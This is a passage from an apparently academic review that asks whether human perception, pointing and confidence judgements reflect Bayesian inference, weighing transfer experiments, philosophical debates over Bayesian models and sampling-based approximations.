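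The network in the squared-error example would fail a test with a new prior. Suppose it has learned to output 0.73 for some input when both categories are equally common. If category 1 becomes three times as common as the other, the posterior rises to 0.89, but the network will keep giving 0.73 until it gets more training, because nothing in its input indicates the change. Orhan and Ma describe their tests, which changed only reliability, as a limited form of Bayesian transfer. They also note that networks like theirs need complete retraining after changes as minor as a new target in visual search.

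If observers learn the correct answer after every test trial, they can fill in the missing entry of the table, so their average performance may reflect new learning rather than transfer. Only the first few trials would be informative, and those are usually too noisy to give a clear result. Experimenters can avoid this problem by withholding feedback, provided they check that performance on the old pairings stays the same without it.

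Failing the transfer test would show that the observer did not combine the parts correctly, but perhaps only because they had never learned one of them. Experimenters therefore need to test knowledge of each part separately. Passing would rule out a simple table of responses, but not every alternative to Bayesian inference. For example, a network that pools spikes can handle new reliabilities because its input already reflects them. A test that also changes priors and payoffs is harder to pass by pooling spikes.

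### What people do with new combinations

The strongest evidence that people can use new payoffs comes from pointing experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues, which Maloney and Zhang (2010) review in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*. People practised touching a green circle on a screen within 0.7 seconds, a limit tight enough to make their aim unreliable. The experimenters then introduced penalties for touching an overlapping red circle. People shifted their aim away from the red circle by nearly the best amount, with no sign of gradual improvement. They must have known something about how much their aim varied and combined it with the new payoffs. People did less well in a later study with two penalty areas.

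Sato and Kording tested people on a new pairing of a prior with a noise level. Participants estimated the position of a hidden target from a noisy cue and from what they had learned about where targets tended to be. They trained on one prior with two noise levels, then on a second prior with only one of those levels. When the second prior was then paired with the other noise level, without feedback, they immediately weighted the cue differently than they had under the first prior. This suggests that they had learned the prior and the noise separately rather than memorising a table of responses, although the weight could change in the right direction without changing by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

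Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, made the task harder by having 26 people learn two priors at once. People looked for a hidden octopus, guided by eight dots scattered around its true position. The colour of the dots showed which prior applied. A Bayesian observer gives the average position of the dots a weight of

weight = σ_prior² / (σ_prior² + σ_dots²/8)

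and gives the rest to the average position under the prior. After three blocks of trials with dots that had a spread of 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width, the researchers added dots with a spread of 6%. Under the wider prior, which had a standard deviation of 2.5%, the best weight falls from 0.85 for the 3% dots to 0.58 for the new ones.

People did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the 3% dots (p = 0.103), although the difference was in the right direction. Their guesses on trials without dots showed that they had learned roughly where each octopus tended to be and how much its position varied, so ignorance of the priors does not easily explain the result. In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 new people that one octopus moved around more than the other. These people did give the new dots less weight (p = 0.034), but still far more than they should have. People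 in both experiments saw the true position after every trial, so some may have adjusted their weights in response to this feedback. The weights did not change detectably between the two blocks with the new dots, but people could have learned during the first one.

A Bayesian observer who underestimates the noise could also show too small a change. Maloney and Zhang describe an experiment in which Körding and Wolpert blurred people's view of a cursor as people pointed with it. People relied more on the prior when the blur was greater, although they never saw where the movements with a blurred cursor ended. Their behaviour fitted a Bayesian model, but only if they took noise of 1 centimetre to be 0.67 centimetres and noise of 2 centimetres to be 0.8.

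To separate poor transfer from such misjudgements, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, compared people with a Bayesian observer who shared their estimates of the prior and the noise. The transfer score is the change in the weight people gave to the cue, divided by the change that Bayes' rule predicts from those estimates. A score of 1 means full transfer, and 0 means none. If someone's estimates imply that the weight should fall from 0.9 to 0.7, but it falls only to 0.8, the score is 0.5.

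In the first experiment, people learned two pairings of a prior with a noise level, and were then tested on a new pairing of a familiar prior with a familiar noise level. During the test they no longer saw the target's position, but they still saw their total score. The average transfer score was about 0.5 in a group of 96 people and in a second group of 159. Learning the priors one at a time did not clearly help. People did no better on the last ten trials with the new pairing than on the first ten, so they were probably not learning from the score display.

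In a second experiment, the new noise level lay either between two levels that people had practised or beyond them. In the larger of two groups, the median transfer score was about 0.84 within the practised range and 0.40 outside it. The smaller group showed a similar difference, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

These results count against a table that cannot fill gaps, which would give a score of zero, and against an observer who applies Bayes' rule equally well at every noise level. A Bayesian model fitted the data better than a straight-line rule or a model based on remembered examples, but it does not explain why transfer was worse outside the practised range. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn a mapping from what they see to an approximate posterior, which works well within the range they have experienced and less well beyond it. A trained network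 could behave the same way.

All these experiments with people measured where they pointed, not how confident they were. The results may not carry over to confidence, because Gunniya Prakash and colleagues found that people's choices can follow the Bayesian prediction when their confidence does not. The octopus task could test this if people also reported a range that they thought had a given chance of containing the octopus. When the spread of the dots doubles from 3% to 6% of the screen's width under the wider prior, the standard deviation of the posterior rises from 0.98% to 1.62%. If people ignored the prior when judging their confidence, the standard deviation implied by their ranges would instead double, from 1.06% to 2.12%.

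## When does a close approximation count as Bayesian inference?

Partial transfer suggests a procedure between looking up stored responses and applying Bayes' rule. Most rules that fit confidence ratings well also fall between the two, because they come close to the posterior without reproducing it. Whether any of them counts as approximate Bayesian inference depends on what a Bayesian model describes, which psychologists and philosophers have long disputed.

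### Three levels of explanation

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that is useful. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the form in which the system holds the information. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A calculator and a child with a pencil both find that 17 plus 25 is 42, so they match at the computational level, although the calculator adds in binary with transistors and the child carries a one.

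The same distinction applies to confidence. In the task with two fixed stimuli, the Bayesian observer and someone who divides x by σ² out of habit give the same ratings and differ only in how they compute them.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argue in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that most Bayesian models of cognition belong at the computational level. They compare such a model to a theory of aerodynamics, which explains what a bird's wing must do without describing bones and muscles. If people's behaviour matches the best solution to a problem, that may explain why they behave as they do, but it does not mean that they compute the solution exactly, which Griffiths and colleagues consider impossible in complex tasks. For example, humans have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, and exact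 inference from an arbitrary pattern of receptor activity would take far too much computation.

Griffiths and colleagues add that a correct account of a mechanism should fit behaviour better than a correct account of its function, because only the mechanism explains how behaviour deviates from that function. On this view, the linear rule could describe how people judge tilted gratings and the posterior could describe what the rule is for, so the rule's better fit would not be evidence against a Bayesian explanation. But this argument does not protect the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, which predicts that trials with the same posterior get the same rating, because ratings can contradict that prediction whatever mechanism produces them.

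### Are the probabilities real?

Realists hold that the brain represents priors and likelihoods and operates on them, at least approximately. The philosopher Rescorla defends this view. He argues that many Bayesian models are well confirmed and explain behaviour better than non-Bayesian ones, which is good reason to think they are approximately true. He also argues that realism explains more than instrumentalism, which treats the models as tools for prediction that we should not take even semi-literally.

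For example, suppose an experimenter changes how common a category is, and people's choices, bets and confidence all shift together. A realist can explain this by a single stored prior that all three depend on. An instrumentalist can predict the shift with the same equations but doesn't identify a common cause. However, the results on confidence are harder to explain with a single stored prior, because people gave the same prior more weight in their confidence than in their choices.

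Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann argue that realism about Bayesian models is unwarranted, and recommend staying agnostic about whether the models are true. They contend that the Bayesian approach isn't simpler, more unifying or more rational than other approaches to uncertainty, and that it is debatable whether the evidence supports it better. Their caution seems right for confidence. Even if Rescorla is right about perception or movement, Bayesian models of confidence ratings have often done worse than rival models, so we cannot simply apply his argument from confirmation to them.

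Williams and Drayson point out that realism is also a separate issue from a model's level. Some Bayesian models only relate inputs to outputs, while others describe the neural mechanism in between, and a researcher can take either kind literally or as a useful fiction. For instance, someone could believe that people's confidence really follows the posterior without having a view about how neurons produce it.

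### The case against Bayesian models

*Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Jones and Love, 2011) criticised attempts to explain the mind from its tasks and environment with little attention to mechanism. Without constraints from mechanisms, different priors and likelihoods may fit the same data equally well.

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) bases its case on examples of this flexibility. One concerns the preference for slow movement that Constant and colleagues later used to study confidence. Objects often seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss and colleagues explained this with a prior for slow speeds, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for it. They also improved the fit by adding a function relating contrast to perceived contrast. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem to move even faster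 at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that a Bayesian model could fit this too, with a prior that increases at high speeds.

Researchers have the same freedom in choosing utilities, which measure how much a person values each outcome. Goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive before they can see where the ball is going, although they would save more penalties by waiting. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that diving is rational if goalkeepers feel worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after diving. Bowers and Davis find this plausible. But if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could also have called that optimal by assuming that goalkeepers only want to stop the ball.

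Bayesian models of confidence have this freedom too. In Adler and Ma's Task B, any boundary beyond 5.2 degrees is Bayesian under some belief about the noise, so choices at one noise level can't refute a Bayesian model whose beliefs can be freely adjusted. Refuting it requires many conditions, with the same beliefs in all of them.

Bowers and Davis also object that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with rivals. Any procedure that does a job reasonably well will give answers similar to the best ones, so a close match to a Bayesian model is weak evidence for that model unless a plausible alternative fits worse. For example, the linear rule in Task B is almost as accurate as the Bayesian one. In research on confidence, however, several groups have now tested Bayesian models against rivals and found that the rivals fit better.

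Rahnev, in *The Bayesian brain*, argues against the realist claim. He proposes that "Bayesian brain" should refer only to realism, because the view that people behave as if they used Bayes' rule is not a claim about the brain. He argues that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for many of the neural responses that researchers assume. The response to a tilted bar depends on the bar's tilt, colour and size, the lighting, and the person's attention and alertness. To find the probability of a tilt, the brain would have to average over every combination of the variables other than tilt. With 20 such variables at ten levels each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations.

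Rahnev adds that neural activity never stops, so it is unclear which part counts as "the response" to a stimulus. The brain also has to learn which stimuli exist and what responses they cause, whereas the usual models assume that it already knows. These are strong reasons to doubt that the brain applies Bayes' rule exactly to everything it perceives, but weaker reasons to doubt that it approximates the result, since Orhan and Ma's small networks learned to perform close to optimally without going through every combination.

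### Flexible frameworks and testable hypotheses

Griffiths and colleagues reply that the critics confuse models with frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions and data can refute it, whereas researchers judge a framework, which is a general approach to building models, by whether its models are productive. They argue that nobody can directly falsify the Bayesian framework, but that the same is true of the idea that cognition emerges from networks of simple units.

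They also argue that Bayesian models look unusually flexible only because their builders have to state the priors, likelihoods and utilities. Other models contain similar choices that attract less attention. For example, people recognise common words faster, and the advantage grows with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Many network models build in a logarithm because it fits the data, whereas a Bayesian model of reading derives the effect from how probable each word is.

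On their account, hardly anyone believes that the mind literally stores priors as distributions and multiplies them by likelihoods. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues had similarly replied to Jones and Love that the fundamentalism they criticised did not exist. Bowers and Davis (2012) were unconvinced. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, they quoted leading Bayesian researchers who wrote of "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels". They also doubted that working out the best solution in detail adds much if the mechanism is not Bayesian, unless it leads to a prediction that other models miss.

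Research on confidence provides at least one example of such a benefit. Without Rausch and Zehetleitner's analysis of the Bayesian solution, researchers might have kept interpreting rising confidence on errors as a sign of a heuristic.

Xue and colleagues apply the distinction between models and frameworks to confidence. The Bayesian confidence hypothesis assumes that people estimate the probability of being correct, know the task, and compute without error. Only the first assumption is necessary for a theory to be Bayesian. Researchers can relax the other two to rescue a Bayesian account from results that contradict it, but if they relax them freely, the account can fit anything. Support for the hypothesis would not confirm the Bayesian framework, because researchers can state the hypothesis in purely statistical terms without the framework.

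Xue and colleagues show that the raw-evidence observer can be described in Bayesian terms, as someone severely limited in their ability or willingness to move their criteria. This description fits their data, but it adds nothing testable unless there is evidence for the limit besides the ratings it is supposed to explain. The label "approximately Bayesian" has the same weakness when it means only that an observer's answers are similar to those of Bayesian inference.

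### Samples in place of probabilities

Some procedures approximate Bayes' rule without any step that looks like it. Griffiths and colleagues describe one by Shi and colleagues, in which people compare what they see with examples in memory. Suppose that someone remembers five examples from category +1 and five from category −1, and gets a measurement of 1 when σ is 1. They count each example according to its similarity to the measurement. If similarity falls off in the same way as the Gaussian likelihood, each +1 example counts as 1 and each −1 example as 0.135. The share for +1 is then

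5 / (5 + 5 × 0.135) = 0.88

which is exactly the posterior. If the person instead remembers 15 examples of +1 and five of −1, the share rises to 0.96, the posterior when +1 is three times as common. The mix of examples in memory does the work of the prior, and similarity does the work of the likelihood.

In *The sampling brain*, Sanborn and Chater (2017) develop their 2016 proposal that the brain draws samples from the posterior and never calculates probabilities. In their account, the brain's state at any moment represents one possibility, and more probable possibilities come up more often. One of their examples is the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random, with chances that depend on the units they connect to. After training, the network produces patterns of activity at roughly the right frequencies, although no unit stores a probability.

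The Metropolis algorithm, a common way of drawing samples, can avoid the huge sums in Rahnev's argument. Suppose a person is judging how many dots flashed on a screen and currently has 23 in mind. The algorithm picks a nearby number, such as 22. If 22 is more probable than 23, it moves there. If 22 is half as probable, it moves there half the time and otherwise stays at 23. Over a long run, each number comes up in proportion to its posterior probability.

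The algorithm compares only two possibilities at a time, so it never needs the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is a total over all of them. But it still needs the ratio of the two posteriors, which depends on the priors and likelihoods. The brain could therefore sample without computing the probability of any option, but something in it would still have to reflect both prior knowledge and the evidence.

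Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, use samples to explain confidence. In their model, a person chooses the answer that most of the samples support, and confidence depends on the share of samples that agree with the choice. A raw share would be too extreme when there are only a few samples. One sample always agrees with itself, so confidence would always be 100%. The model therefore combines the samples with a prior, which in the simplest case is like adding one imaginary sample for each answer. If S of N samples agree with the choice,

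confidence = (S + 1) / (N + 2)

The table shows the possible results with five samples and how often each occurs when the posterior for one of the two answers is 0.7.

| Samples that agree | Raw share | Confidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 39% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 44% |

Someone who knew the posterior would always choose the more probable answer and be right 70% of the time. With five independent samples, the less probable answer sometimes gets the majority, so the person is right only 63% of the time. The raw share averages 0.75 and the adjusted confidence 0.68, so the imaginary samples remove more than half of the overconfidence. When the number of samples is fixed, they don't change how trials rank by confidence, so researchers could not detect them from ratings with free criteria.

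For choices, Zhu and colleagues assume that people stop sampling when one answer is far enough ahead. If the required lead is two samples, a person might stop with two out of two, three out of four or four out of six samples favouring the chosen answer. By the formula above, confidence is then 0.75, 0.67 or 0.63. Slower decisions therefore get lower confidence, as they do in people, without a separate penalty for time.

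*Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* interprets a subjective probability as the tendency of an internal model to produce a certain sample. A brain that tended to produce "+1" on 70% of occasions would have a probability of 0.7 for +1 in this sense. A realist could accept that tendency as a representation, even though no part of the system has to hold the number 0.7.

### Do more resources make the errors smaller?

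*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* rejects the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, on any reasonable understanding of approximation. Producing answers close to the Bayesian ones is not enough to count as Bayesian inference. The straight line in Task B stays close to the Bayesian boundary, but someone could draw the same line with a ruler, without doing any Bayesian inference.

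The term "Bayesian inference" would be more informative if it were reserved for approximations that meet three conditions. An observer's errors should shrink as it uses more resources on a judgement, its answers should change correctly when the task changes, and its remaining errors should follow from a limit that researchers specified in advance.

Sampling meets the condition about resources. The table shows what happens as the number of independent samples grows when the posterior is 0.7.

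| Samples | Chooses the more probable answer | Typical error in the raw share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.20 |
| 25 | 98% | 0.09 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) cites Jacob Bernoulli's estimate that it takes more than 25,000 samples to have 1,000-to-1 odds of being within 0.02 of the right probability. Bernoulli's method was cautious, and a modern calculation gives fewer than 7,000, but that is still far too many for a quick judgement.

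There is some evidence that people behave this way. Zhu and colleagues point to experiments in which people chose the more probable option more consistently when the rewards were larger, as they would if they drew more samples. However, people who try harder might do better with almost any procedure. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, tested a sampling model's predictions about how time pressure and mental load affect probability judgements, and only partly confirmed them.

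The linear rule does not meet this condition, because thinking for longer would not move its boundary closer to the Bayesian one. Bending the line could reduce the error, but that would create a new rule and require a way to find out which direction to bend it. A fixed penalty per unit of time even gets less accurate when decisions take very long.

Practice should not count as a resource here, because a table of stored responses also becomes more accurate with practice, and nobody would call that inference. Extra viewing time shouldn't count either, since it provides more evidence, which would make most rules more accurate. A fair test would remove the stimulus and vary only how long people have to think. Constant and colleagues did something close to this with their two-second wait, and people still gave the prior too little weight in their choices.

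### Does the answer change with the task?

A new prior in Task B would be a severe test of whether the linear rule transfers. The table shows where the Bayesian boundary should be when the two categories are equally common and when the narrow category is three times as common as the wide one.

| Noise σ | Equally common | Narrow category three times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.2° | 6.9° |
| 5° | 8.3° | 12.7° |
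| 10° | 12.6° | 24.3° |

A straight line could still come fairly close, but its slope would have to rise from about 0.7 to 1.7 degrees per degree of noise, and the linear rule gives no way to work out that change. If people moved their boundaries by the right amounts as soon as they heard about the new prior, without feedback, they would have to know something the rule leaves out. The rule might then describe the result of an inference. If they kept the old slope until feedback led them to change it, the rule would be a habit.

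An observer who judges confidence by counting samples would not need a new rule when the prior changes. If the prior odds of an answer triple, a posterior of 0.7 rises to 0.875, and more of the samples support that answer. This works only if the samples come from the new posterior. An observer who relies on remembered examples would pass if the new prior came from experience but fail if it came from an announcement, because an announcement does not change those memories.

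The time penalty should depend on how much difficulty varies from trial to trial. The penalty Calder-Travis and colleagues found was too large for their task, which suggests that people had not adjusted it correctly, whether it came from habit or a mistaken belief about difficulty.

### Do the errors follow from a stated limit?

An error is evidence for approximate inference if we could have predicted it from a limit on the system. So far, the linear rule's slopes have only been fitted to the data. We can't test Adler and Ma's suggestion about the brain's energy and wiring against the rule until someone derives the slopes from such a limit.

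It is easier to test the proposal that the time penalty arises because people mistake flicker for differences in difficulty. If it is right, adding flicker without changing the range of difficulties should increase the penalty.

Sampling makes the most precise predictions of the three, because the same small number of samples has to account for several errors. With five samples and one imaginary sample for each answer, nobody should report a probability above 0.86 or below 0.14. Judgements of mutually exclusive events should also add up to more than the judgement that any one of them will happen. Suppose people judge how likely a train is to be late because of snow, because of a signal fault and because of a missing driver, and only one of these can happen. Each judgement includes an imaginary sample in favour of the event, so the three should add up to 0.29 more than a single judgement that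 the train will be late for one of these reasons. If the limits on reported probabilities implied five samples and the excess in the sum implied fifty, with the same prior, that would count against the model.

Using few samples also affects how much judgements vary. Repeated judgements of the same event should vary most when their average is near 0.5, and the imaginary samples should reduce both the variation and the range of averages. Zhu and colleagues report that four experiments confirmed this reduction. So there is fairly good evidence that sampling describes some features of explicit probability judgements.

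Perceptual confidence is harder to explain this way. In the experiment by Gunniya Prakash and colleagues, people's confidence took account of the noise but ignored which orientations were possible. Suppose the same measurement has a posterior of 0.73 under one set of possible orientations and 0.98 under another. With five samples, average confidence should be about 0.69 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. This difference is smaller than the Bayesian one but still large.

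With only one sample, confidence would always be 0.67, so it wouldn't depend on the range of orientations, as people's confidence didn't, but it wouldn't depend on the noise either. In this model, noise and the range of orientations affect confidence only by changing the posterior, so no number of samples could make a person's confidence sensitive to one but not the other. The samples would have to come from a posterior that already left out the range of orientations. Having too few samples can't explain that omission, and a model that simply assumed it would be open to the same objection as the prior that rises at high speeds.
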